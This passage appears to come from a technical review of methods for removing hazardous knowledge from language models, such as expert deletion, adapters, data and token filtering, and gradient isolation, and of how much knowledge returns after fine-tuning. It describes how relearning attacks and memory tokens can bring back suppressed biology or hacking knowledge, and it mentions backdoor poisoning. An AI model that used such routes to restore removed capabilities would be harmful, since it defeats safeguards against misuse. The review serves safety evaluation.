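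General ability falls somewhat. The three public models lose 4.0 to 5.6 points on MMLU, mostly in biology and health subjects, while RMU alone lowers scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

The cybersecurity results are similar, with public models scoring 26–29%. But deleting the new experts from the Gemma 4 model lowered its scores on both WMDP-Cyber and school mathematics problems by 9.5 points. Those experts evidently held more than cybersecurity knowledge, or had become necessary for other tasks.

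To check whether deleting any eight experts per layer would reduce knowledge of biology, Jin and colleagues deleted eight random original experts per layer from the trained Intern-S2 model as it was before RMU, using five random seeds. The WMDP-Bio score averaged 78.9%, almost the same as before the deletion, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the new experts. The MMLU score was about 82% in both cases.

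This rules out that deleting any eight experts would cause the same drop. But it is a weak control, because the new experts receive most of the weight on biology text, while a random eight out of 256 normally receive very little. A stronger control would be to take the original model, before the training in steps 3 and 4, and delete the eight experts that REX copied. That would show how much of the drop depends on the training and how much comes from finding the experts that biology text uses most.

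### How much knowledge actually moves

"Relocation" suggests that the hazardous knowledge leaves the original parameters and ends up in the new experts. The ablations support a more modest description.

Deleting the new experts lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 18.9 points on Qwen3.5, 15.1 on Intern-S2 and only 6.0 on Gemma 4. Including the small losses during training, the steps before RMU remove 16–35% of the original models' score above guessing, while RMU alone removes 56–86%. Combining the two works better than either alone, so the new experts help, but most of the drop in score comes from RMU, which is known to hide knowledge. On Gemma 4, a separately tuned version of RMU lowered the score to 29.2%, below REX's score.

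On Qwen3.5, the gap between the model with and without the new experts is 18.9 points before RMU and 48.4 points after it. The new experts are identical in both cases, so the extra 29.5 points can't come from knowledge they gained in between.

A likely explanation is that the new experts let the model bypass RMU's changes. On Qwen3.5, RMU changes only the MLPs in layers 7 to 9 of 40, so that biology text produces meaningless activations there. The later layers still contain whatever knowledge they had before. With the new experts back in place, the router gives them most of the weight on biology text, including in layers 7 to 9, and the later layers may again receive usable activations. In that case, the new experts work partly as a switch, like the component in the town's bridge example that only passed the date on.

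This is an inference from the numbers, and a simple experiment could test it. If Jin and colleagues put back only the new experts in layers 7 to 9 and the score rose to around 60%, most of the restored knowledge would have been in the public model already. The new experts probably do more than activate that knowledge, since REX withstood later fine-tuning better than RMU did. But the rise from 32.4% to 80.8% is not by itself evidence that they store all the biology knowledge behind that 48.4-point gain.

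"Relocation" also overstates what happened in four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology. In these, the researchers set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so hazardous text could change only the router. The new experts remained slightly noisy copies of the originals, and any knowledge they held came from copying. To remove that knowledge from the originals, the researchers could only weaken them and hope that training on general text would erode the rest.

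In the biology experiment with Intern-S2, the new experts did learn, and Jin and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the training. Hiding the new experts on general text and adding the router penalties made the complete model worse at biology, and there is no sign that these steps put more biology knowledge in the removable experts. With only the update mask, the model scored 84.2% on WMDP-Bio before the new experts were deleted and 68.4% after. With the full method, it scored 79.4% before and 64.3% after. Deletion therefore lowered the score by 15.8 points with the mask alone and by 15.1 points with the full method.

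Restoration was also incomplete on Intern-S2. After RMU, putting the new experts back raised the score only to 61.9%, compared with 83.4% originally, so an approved user would get a worse model than the one the developer started with. The missing knowledge clearly hadn't moved into the new experts. Much of it was probably still in the model, blocked by RMU rather than destroyed by REX, since the complete model returned to 78.6% after fine-tuning on instructions from which the researchers had removed the life-science material.

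### Offloading into adapters and caches

REX keeps nearly all of the original parameters and tries to remove knowledge from them. In *Knowledge Offloading*, Galliamov, Choenni and Titov (2026) permanently remove parts of the original network and train small modules to make up for the loss. Their method works on ordinary models without experts.

Their method, KOFF, freezes the original weights and learns a mask $z$ that keeps or removes each output channel (one entry in the output of a weight matrix). All domains share this mask. Each domain, such as history or mathematics, also gets a LoRA adapter and a learned key-value cache. Attention heads match keys and add up values much as a key-value memory layer does, and the cache gives them 256 extra pairs per layer that don't come from any text. For a domain $d$ with adapter correction $\Delta W_d$, a layer computes

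$$y = z\odot(Wx+\Delta W_d x).$$

The mask applies to the sum, so an adapter can't revive a channel that the mask has removed.

The training program compares the smaller network's predictions with those of the original model. On text from a domain, it attaches that domain's module and adjusts both the module and the mask, so the mask can remove whatever the module can restore. On general text, it attaches a randomly chosen module and adjusts only the mask, to protect abilities that every domain needs.

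With about 12% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model removed, KOFF scored 52.0% on MMLU. The original model scored 56.0%, and a model with the same amount removed but no modules scored 24.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 66.7% to 60.3%. Learning the mask and the modules together worked slightly better than pruning first and training the modules afterwards. When the researchers removed 20% of the network, the modules could no longer compensate and performance dropped sharply.

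This shows that modules can replace lost capacity, but not that the shared network has lost the knowledge they supply. The training objective rewards small size and faithful predictions, and doesn't penalize the network for keeping knowledge of a domain. The model fails without its modules, but this doesn't prove that the domain knowledge is gone, because the model lost general ability too.

Galliamov and colleagues ran a more informative test with six languages, giving each language a module and measuring perplexity with every combination of text and module. Each language had the lowest perplexity with its own module, so the modules had specialised. But the smaller network predicted Italian better with another language's module (perplexity 19.5 to 23.3) than the original model did (24.7), and the same happened with French. This is strange because the modules were trained to imitate the original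 model, and it makes it hard to argue that knowledge of Italian had moved out of the shared network.

The mask itself provides better evidence. It removed about 70% of the MLP neurons most specific to particular languages, but only 4–5% of the most general ones, so the division between shared and specialised neurons seems real but incomplete. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that a developer could reserve a sensitive module for trusted users, but they leave the necessary adversarial tests to future work. The developer also has to define the domains in advance, and all the experiments used base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

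### A memory token for each concept

The removable parts can be much smaller than an adapter. *Knowledge Externalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes how to move what an image-and-text model knows about a concept, such as a famous person, into memory tokens. These are learned vectors that the developer places in front of the prompt.

A third-party summary of *Knowledge Externalization* gives the training steps and results. In each step, the model processes the same image and question twice. The pass without the memory token $E$ raises the loss on the right answer, and the pass with the token lowers it:

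$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}, \qquad (\theta,E)\leftarrow(\theta,E)-\gamma\,\nabla_{(\theta,E)} L_{\text{recover}}.$$

With Donald Trump as the concept, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 failed every test question about him without the token and recovered all its original answers with it. Its score on unrelated questions about text in images fell only from 58.2 to 56.9. A version of the method that first made the model forget and then tried to restore the knowledge recovered 6% of the answers.

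The second update changes the weights $\theta$ as well as the token, so the facts could remain in the weights, and the model could learn to output them only when the token is present, like a password. That would also explain the results so far. Forgetting first worked poorly, which fits this possibility because it suggests that a token can't easily supply the knowledge on its own.

The method can also teach the model a new fact about a concept by training only the token, so tokens can hold some information. But this doesn't show where the old facts are stored. A more direct test would be to give the token to a similar model that had never learned about the person, or to fine-tune the model without the token and measure how quickly it recovers the answers.

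Moving several concepts is harder because their updates interfere with each other. With three concepts, the model failed only 34% of the questions it was supposed to fail. The remedy is to multiply each recovery update to the weights by $e^{-\lambda(s+1)}$, where $s$ measures how closely the update aligns with those for earlier concepts. With $\lambda=0.5$, an update unrelated to the earlier ones shrinks to 61% of its size, and one in the same direction shrinks to 37%. This scaling raised the failure rate to 97%.

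Three concepts is a very small number, and all three had a name and a recognisable appearance. Nobody has shown that a token could hold a diffuse subject like virology. When the developer uses several tokens at once, their order affects how much the model recovers. The tokens also create a security problem, because anyone who obtains one can bring the removed knowledge back.

### Redirecting mislabelled images

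REM has a simpler aim, because nobody wants to restore what it removes. Schoepf and colleagues designed it for image classifiers trained on corrupted data, such as mislabeled photographs, when the developer has found only some of the corrupted images. Ordinary unlearning tends to fail in this case, because the supposedly clean images used to repair the model include undetected corrupted ones, which teach it the corruption again.

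REM accepts that the model will relearn some of the corruption and tries to control where this happens:

1. Add new neurons to the trained network.
2. Use NPO to remove the known corrupted images from the original neurons.
3. Repair the network by training on all the images, including the corrupted ones. Every image uses all the original neurons. The known corrupted images also share one fixed set of new neurons, while each other image gets its own random set. NPO continues to act on the original neurons so that they don't relearn the known corrupted images.
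4. Delete the new neurons.

The second step keeps the new component from staying empty. Once the original neurons no longer hold the corruption, the new neurons can learn it.

In one test, an attacker put a small pattern on some training images and labelled them all as the same class. The network learned to give that label to 99% of images with the pattern. Only half of the corrupted images had been identified, but after REM the original neurons alone gave the attacker's label to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes.

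The following results are for a small network trained on photographs. Schoepf and colleagues averaged them over three kinds of corruption, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images known.

| Method | Right label on corrupted images | Right label on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
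| REM without redirection | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM does much better than retraining, but only because retraining still uses all the corrupted images that nobody has found. As with REX, the new component accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement: redirection adds about four points. Most of the gain over NPO comes from repairing the network while NPO continues.

The experiments used small classifiers and wrong labels, so they are weak evidence about knowledge in language models. Wrong labels, like random strings, are unusually easy to separate, and removing them makes the network more accurate. There is much less reason to expect training to move true facts about dangerous viruses into a language model's new neurons, and the model may need some of those facts for questions it is supposed to answer.

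## Leaving the data out instead, and the problem of missed labels

Data filtering keeps the unwanted material out of training, whereas most of the methods so far let a model learn it and then try to remove it. If the filter finds all of the material, the result is the retrained reference model, so there is no residue to look for, no co-adaptation to repair and no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to revive. The developer doesn't need a special architecture, only a program that filters the data before training.

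For a subject that should be off limits to every user, a developer with a perfect filter would probably have no reason to do anything other than leave the data out of training. But real filters make mistakes, and an ordinary model learns from every document they miss.

### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their full filter has two stages. A language model first listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple program searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this stage, which took almost no compute. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to discard, using less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

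They tried two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it discarded 5% of the data.

Neither filter noticeably harmed other abilities. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to score each possible answer to a WMDP biology question without seeing the others. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did somewhat better, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original directions, lowered multiple-choice scores further. Some of the remaining score may be test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the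 original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues in the options may remain.

The filtered models' main advantage was that they withstood far more fine-tuning than the unlearned ones, although they could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Adding documents with false biology to the final phase of training did not improve on filtering. Those documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because they taught the test's vocabulary.

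According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so removing everything it flags would also discard useful text. The 2% it misses may matter more, because training sets are so large. If 1% of 550 billion tokens were hazardous, a filter that missed 2% of them would leave 110 million hazardous tokens in the training data.

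### Filtering tokens

A document on farming may contain one sentence about a dangerous virus. A document filter has to either discard the whole document or let the sentence through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

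To get labels, they picked 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Labeling the whole training set this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because only context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its labels matched the original ones on about 89% of tokens.

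Rathi and Radford tested two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, while reducing knowledge of biology less.

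Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. Like GRAM's compute ratio, these figures exaggerate differences in loss, but the effect was also large on the other tests. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences.

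After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused ordinary questions no more than before. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model's success may be surprising, since a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to be bad at recognising questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford think it learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would also explain why filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

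### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class with downloadable weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company limited the model's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

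On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Filtering thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still outperformed its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) notes that Moonshot accepts that the model can still find security flaws.

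This effect is much weaker than in the research on biology and medicine, and the scores don't show why. The filter may have missed a lot of material, or a model that is very good at programming may need little else to find flaws in programs. Better labels would help only in the first case. Moonshot also stated a more modest aim than removal, which was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

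### Retraining in shards, and copying an unlearned model

Filtering happens before training, so it can't help with a deletion request that arrives afterwards. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for instance by a vote. Each model trains on its shard slice by slice, and the developer saves a checkpoint after each slice. To delete an item, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the slice containing it and retrains only that model from there, without the item.

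The deletion is exact, because no other model was trained on the item. With 20 shards, one request means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. But 20 random requests would on average affect $1-(19/20)^{20}$, or 64%, of the shards, and a request to remove all of virology would probably affect every one. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model. FlexOlmo avoids much of this handicap by using a shared public expert, and removing data from it is exact for a similar reason.

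Another option is distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues, in their experiment with English and Korean, showed that matching outputs can leave hidden knowledge in the weights. They suggest applying unlearning to the original model first and then training a fresh network to copy it. The fresh network learns to behave like the unlearned model but doesn't inherit the weights in which the knowledge survived. Rathi and Radford describe the result as comparable to a model trained only on harmless data. The tests were small, though. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they used models with at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

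Missed labels should also do less harm in distillation than in filtering. If a hazardous document slips into the text used for copying, the new network learns the unlearned model's poor predictions for it rather than the words that actually come next. This protects the new network only where the original unlearning worked, so it would still copy knowledge of a hazardous subject that the unlearning data didn't cover.

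### Absorption

The case for isolating knowledge instead of filtering it out depends largely on what happens to documents that the labelling misses. A model trained on filtered data still sees these documents, and all its parameters can learn from them. With SGTM or GRAM, absorption may put some of what the model learns from them in the removable component, even though they are unlabelled.

A small example shows how this could happen. Let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be the activity of a kept neuron and a reserved one on Spanish text, and let the output be $a h_a + b h_b$. If the output is too low by $e$, a gradient step adds $\eta e h_a$ to $a$ and $\eta e h_b$ to $b$. The kept weight's share of the resulting correction is

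$$\frac{h_a^2}{h_a^2+h_b^2}.$$

At the start, when both neurons are equally active, the share is a half. If labelled Spanish text has made the reserved neuron three times as active as the kept one, the share falls to a tenth. Also, once the reserved neuron predicts Spanish well, $e$ is small, so an unlabelled Spanish text changes little anywhere.

The further effect probably matters more in practice. Each layer of Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model had 31 kept neurons for every reserved one. If each kept neuron were a third as active as the reserved one, the kept neurons would still make $31/(31+9)$, or 78%, of the correction.

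Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly. They gave new English and Spanish stories, without masking, to a bilingual model they had trained with perfect labels, and measured the size of each parameter group's gradient relative to the size of its parameters, $|\nabla_\theta|/|\theta|$. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the kept ones, and English stories did the opposite. Relative gradients in the reserved parameters were also much larger for Spanish than for English.

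This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The kept parameters responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, so gradient size alone would suggest that they were learning Spanish too. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that gradient direction also matters. Measuring gradients relative to the size of the parameters also favours a small group. If individual weights are similar in size throughout, the kept group's total size in each block is about $\sqrt{31}$, or 5.6, times the reserved group's. A relative gradient twice as large in the reserved group would then be only about a third as large in absolute terms. Because every label was correct during training, the test also doesn't show what unlabelled Spanish does before the reserved neurons have specialised.

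Absorption also makes it hard to combine the two approaches. A developer might want to filter out clearly dangerous documents and have a removable component absorb what the model learns from doubtful ones. But the component specialises by training on the clearly dangerous documents, so discarding all of them would prevent it from learning to absorb knowledge from the rest.

### How much leaks

A better test is to measure what the model still knows after ablation. Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish to get a curve of Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. They used this curve to find how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to learn as much Spanish as an SGTM model retained.

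In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

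The true figure may be higher. For this measurement, Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for tokens that ablation makes extremely improbable, so some of the apparent ignorance of Spanish could be damage that is easy to repair. The figure is also measured in tokens, and a model learns far more from the first million tokens of a new language than from the last million. A leakage of 0.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model kept only 0.7% of what it could have learned from the unlabelled text. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a difference of more than a hundredfold.

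The leakage rate fell consistently as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But the training data grew in proportion, so the same labelling error rate left about eight times as many Spanish tokens unlabelled. The total leakage, measured in tokens' worth of Spanish, would shrink only if the leakage rate fell by more than a factor of eight.

Nobody knows whether the documents a filter misses matter more or less as models get larger. Rathi and Radford got better results with larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a skill from a few examples. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. But those documents were written to plant a behaviour, and an ordinary virology paper that a filter misses may have much less effect.

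Shilov and colleagues also simulated classifiers that caught different shares of the Spanish text and wrongly flagged different shares of the English. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did in nearly all cases, except when the classifier caught all the Spanish text. Its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught 40–80%. But models trained with SGTM were usually worse at English, most of all when the classifier was good. A developer whose classifier catches 98% of hazardous text would therefore accept nearly the full loss in general ability for a smaller improvement in removal.

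### Half the labels, and the wrong identifiers

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on their four dual-use domains with half of the labels removed, using models with 400 million parameters. On unlabelled text, GRAM used and trained the core and every module together, while the filtered model and the LoRA baseline treated that text as general data. After all the modules were removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted domains, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. It scored 0.96 on general text, slightly below the filtered model's 0.99.

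The difference is large and was consistent across three training runs. Roland and colleagues attribute it to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. They also had to shrink each module for this experiment, from 10% of the size of an ordinary model's MLP to 1.25%.

Roland and colleagues only measured what happened when they removed all four modules at once. Since every module trained on every unlabelled text, some virology could have ended up in the cybersecurity module. Removing all four would hide this, but a company that wanted to give customers the cybersecurity module alone would need to know whether it had happened. The large drop after removal shows that the knowledge was somewhere in the four modules, but not which one. It therefore doesn't establish what they infer from it in their blog post, that modules learn much less from unrelated data than from their own.

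Memorization Sinks has a different problem, because it has to identify repeated copies of a text to give them all the same sinks. In the small story experiment, Ghosal and colleagues randomly changed the identifier on some appearances of each repeated story. The method still worked when they changed up to 10% of appearances, but it isolated the stories much less well at 50%.

The mechanism described earlier may explain this. When a story's usual sinks are active, they predict it well, so the backbone has little left to learn. When the wrong sinks are active, the error is large again and the backbone memorises some of the story. A story that appears 128 times would be paired with the wrong sinks about 13 times at the lower noise level and 64 times at the higher one. Training on other stories can apparently erase what the backbone memorises in 13 such appearances, but not in 64.

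### More compute instead of better labels

Rathi and Radford reach a more optimistic conclusion about filtering with imperfect labels, but it needs careful reading. They first made their labels worse on purpose by flipping each one with probability $r$. Since the classifier was right about 89% of the time to begin with, the new error rate was

$$1-0.89(1-r)-0.11\,r.$$

Flipping a tenth of the labels, for example, raised their error rate from 11% to 18.8%. The extra errors made filtering much less effective, and the first few did the most harm.

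They then argue that a developer can make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively. Even if the filter discards nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, a large enough model can still learn everything else from what remains. In their experiments, stricter thresholds lowered general performance at any given model size, but with enough scale they gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

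However, Rathi and Radford tested this with their best classifier, not with the randomly flipped labels. A stricter threshold catches missed tokens that scored just below the old one, but not medical tokens that the classifier confidently labeled harmless. The experiment therefore supports aggressive filtering when the classifier ranks tokens well, but it doesn't show that filtering tolerates bad labels in general.

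Their results on training the classifier are better evidence of tolerance for crude labels. A token classifier that learned only from labels for whole documents or sentences produced a slightly worse filter than one trained on token labels. They also used a weak 13-million-parameter model to label data for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one, but the same procedure failed for documents. A developer may be able to get a good token filter from fairly crude labels, as long as they are right often enough for the classifier to find the pattern.

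### Random errors and real ones

In nearly all these experiments, the missing or wrong labels were chosen at random, but real classifiers make systematic errors. A word search built from English biology papers will tend to miss a text in Russian, a table of measurements, or a forum post that uses slang. An identifier computed from a text's exact tokens will always treat a reprint with one corrected spelling as a new text.

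Randomly missing labels probably make isolation look more effective than it would be if the gaps were systematic. When labels are removed at random from 20% of the Spanish stories, each unlabelled story closely resembles thousands of labelled ones, so the reserved neurons already respond to it. If the labels were missing from everything about one group of viruses, the virology module would have less chance to specialise in that group, and more of the knowledge might go into the core.

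The effect on filtering is harder to predict. A random fifth of Spanish text is enough to teach a model a lot of Spanish. A classifier's real misses may be mostly borderline documents with little dangerous content, which would make filtering look better than it does in these tests. Or they may include everything on one narrow, dangerous topic, and the filtered model would then learn that topic completely.

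Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment comes closest to real conditions because it used Wikipedia's own topic labels without adding artificial errors. SGTM still removed more biology than either filter. But the classifier that produced the labels also chose the biology articles for the test set. Any biology that it consistently labels as another subject would be missing from both the biology labels and the test set, so the experiment can't show whether SGTM removed it.

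Roland and colleagues leave open the question of what happens when labelling errors aren't random. One way to study this would be to remove the labels from a whole subtopic, such as every article on fungi, and then compare the knowledge of fungi in a filtered model and an ablated one. If absorption works only for text that closely resembles the labelled examples, isolation should have a much smaller advantage in this test than in those where labels were missing at random.

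## Whether removed knowledge comes back with further training

If labelling errors let knowledge of fungi into the kept weights, a test straight after ablation might miss it. Further training is a more sensitive check, and most models go through some anyway. Developers post-train a base model to turn it into an assistant, usually while they still have the removable component and can choose the data. Once the weights are public, other people fine-tune them for unrelated purposes, such as answering a shop's customers. Someone may also deliberately train the model on the removed subject. A method can work well in one of these situations and badly in another, and most papers test only one.

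### What a relearning test can show

A model that recovers a subject after further training may have learned it afresh. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a method for editing finished models, tests unlearned models by fine-tuning them on the TOFU biographies they were supposed to forget. Both the new method and an earlier one do worse after this fine-tuning. But a model that had never seen the biographies would also learn from it, so we can't tell from the scores before and after how much knowledge came back and how much was new.

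The fair comparison is with the retrained reference model. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) lists relearning time among the existing ways to make it. Suppose the unlearned model needs $T_U$ tokens of forget data to reach some target loss, and the reference needs $T_R$. Its head start is then

$$1-\frac{T_U}{T_R}.$$

A value of 0 means that the unlearned model needs as much data to learn the subject as a model that was never trained on it, and 0.9 means that it needs only a tenth as much.

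Separate facts allow an even clearer test. A researcher could train both models on half the articles about the small town, leaving out any that mention the bridge, and then ask each model when the bridge was built. The reference model might pick up the style of the articles, but it cannot learn the date from them. If the unlearned model starts answering 1887, the date was still in its weights.

Slow recovery can also be misleading evidence that knowledge was removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports one relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After a modest amount of training, the version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Some other versions regained very little, either because unlearning had changed almost nothing, so there was nothing to regain,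 or because it had ruined the model's general ability, which made it slow to learn anything.

A model that starts further training at 25% accuracy on the forget data also has more room to rise than one that starts at 60%. To account for this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints from different methods that have nearly the same accuracy on that data and a similar loss on ordinary text.

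### Relearning biology after SGTM

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text. These included models that had never trained on the labelled biology articles. They counted how many biology tokens each model needed to match the biology loss of an ordinary model trained on everything. For comparison, they applied RMU to that ordinary model.

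| Model | Biology tokens needed | Head start over the weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 85% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | −8% |
| SGTM after ablation | 92 million | −8% |

The full training set contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The filtered models and SGTM therefore needed further training on roughly two-thirds as many biology tokens as the training set held. RMU needed only about a tenth as many, so most of the knowledge it appeared to remove must still have been in the model.

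SGTM seems to have no head start, but its general knowledge was slightly worse than the filtered models', so it might have been a slower learner. Shilov and colleagues checked this using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from steps 8,000 and 8,500 of 9,689, when their general knowledge was about as good as SGTM's or slightly worse. From these checkpoints, the weakly filtered model reached the target in about the same number of steps as SGTM. SGTM's biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for only about the first 100 steps. SGTM's weaker general knowledge therefore doesn't explain why it relearned so much more slowly than RMU.

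The same control also gave a less favourable result. SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues suggest that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. Alternatively, ablation may have done some easily repaired damage, which would also help explain why SGTM's biology score had looked implausibly low.

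Counting tokens to a distant target hides this difference, because a model that starts further back and catches up quickly reaches it at the same time as one that started ahead. The isolation test covers any amount of further training, so the early drop counts against SGTM if it came from biology knowledge returning. Deleting a similar number of neurons from the weakly filtered model and repeating the test could help settle this. That model never saw the biology articles, so a similar early drop would suggest that training was repairing damage from the deletion.

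### GRAM and a limited adversary

Roland and colleagues used much less data to represent an adversary with limited resources. In the story experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 128 short passages from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios on the removed topics, where 1 is the score of the ordinary model trained on everything. The last column gives the share of the gap to 1 that fine-tuning closed.

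| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 | 6% |

GRAM and filtering resist further training almost equally well, while MaxEnt loses nearly all its effect. DEMix scored only 0.25 on the core topics, so its resistance, which appears to be by far the highest, reflects how little the model had learned. LoRA's core score was also lower than filtering's, which may explain part of its apparent advantage over filtering.

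GRAM's 0.86 was measured with restricted text updating the general weights 30% of the time. Fine-tuning brought the removed topics back to 0.78 when Roland and colleagues never allowed such updates, and to 0.97, about as bad as MaxEnt, when they always allowed them. Adding a module and later deleting it thus gives little protection if the restricted text could also freely update the general weights.

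For each of the four dual-use domains, the adversary had about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the domain's training text. Roland and colleagues trained each model on this sample for many passes and recorded its best result. Filtering, LoRA and GRAM all resisted relearning well, but MaxEnt did not.

A filtered model can still learn the missing knowledge through further training. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models caught up completely when trained on enough biology, and Roland and colleagues expect at least partial recovery from filtered models when the adversary has much more data or compute. Removal increases the resources needed to restore the knowledge deliberately, but how much this helps depends on whether the adversary can get suitable texts. The training itself may not be a serious obstacle for someone who already has a good collection.

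Roland and colleagues also repeated the test on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning recovered less as the models grew. But the training data grew with the model, while the adversary's sample stayed at half a million tokens, which is about 22% of the smallest model's training text from one domain and 0.2% of the largest model's. A fixed set of texts therefore helps an adversary less against a larger model, but we can't conclude that larger models would resist a proportionally larger set. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because GRAM, LoRA and filtering were all tested with the same sample and followed much the same trend.

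### Harry Potter with the mask disabled

In a test similar to the one with the bridge, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned NULLs on part of the Harry Potter books and measured the loss on other parts. They compared NULLs with the model trained on web pages without the books, and with an ordinary transformer that they had trained with NPO to forget the books.

NPO's effect disappeared within 10 fine-tuning steps. The loss on held-out passages dropped sharply while the model trained on other passages, so its knowledge of the held-out ones must have survived unlearning. With the books' mask disabled, the NULLs model learned at almost the same rate as a model never trained on the books. This is direct evidence for the third part of the isolation test, but it comes from only one source and one model size.

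The group also searched automatically for prompts that would make the model recite the books. They scored the results by the adversarial compression ratio,

$$\frac{\text{length of the recited passage}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt found that produces it}}.$$

If a 10-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 5, and most of the passage must have come from the model rather than the prompt. NULLs had ratios similar to those of the retrained model when the mask was disabled.

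The fine-tuning result is the more convincing of the two, because RMU also withstood an automated search for prompts, but fine-tuning brought the removed knowledge back. Training can create new paths through the network, while a prompt can only use those that already exist.

### Fine-tuning before or after deletion

SGTM, GRAM and NULLs have all been tested against deliberate relearning, but there is little evidence on how ordinary post-training affects them. Roland and colleagues leave the question open for GRAM. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that training penalties might preserve the separation in a NULLs model, but they haven't tested this.

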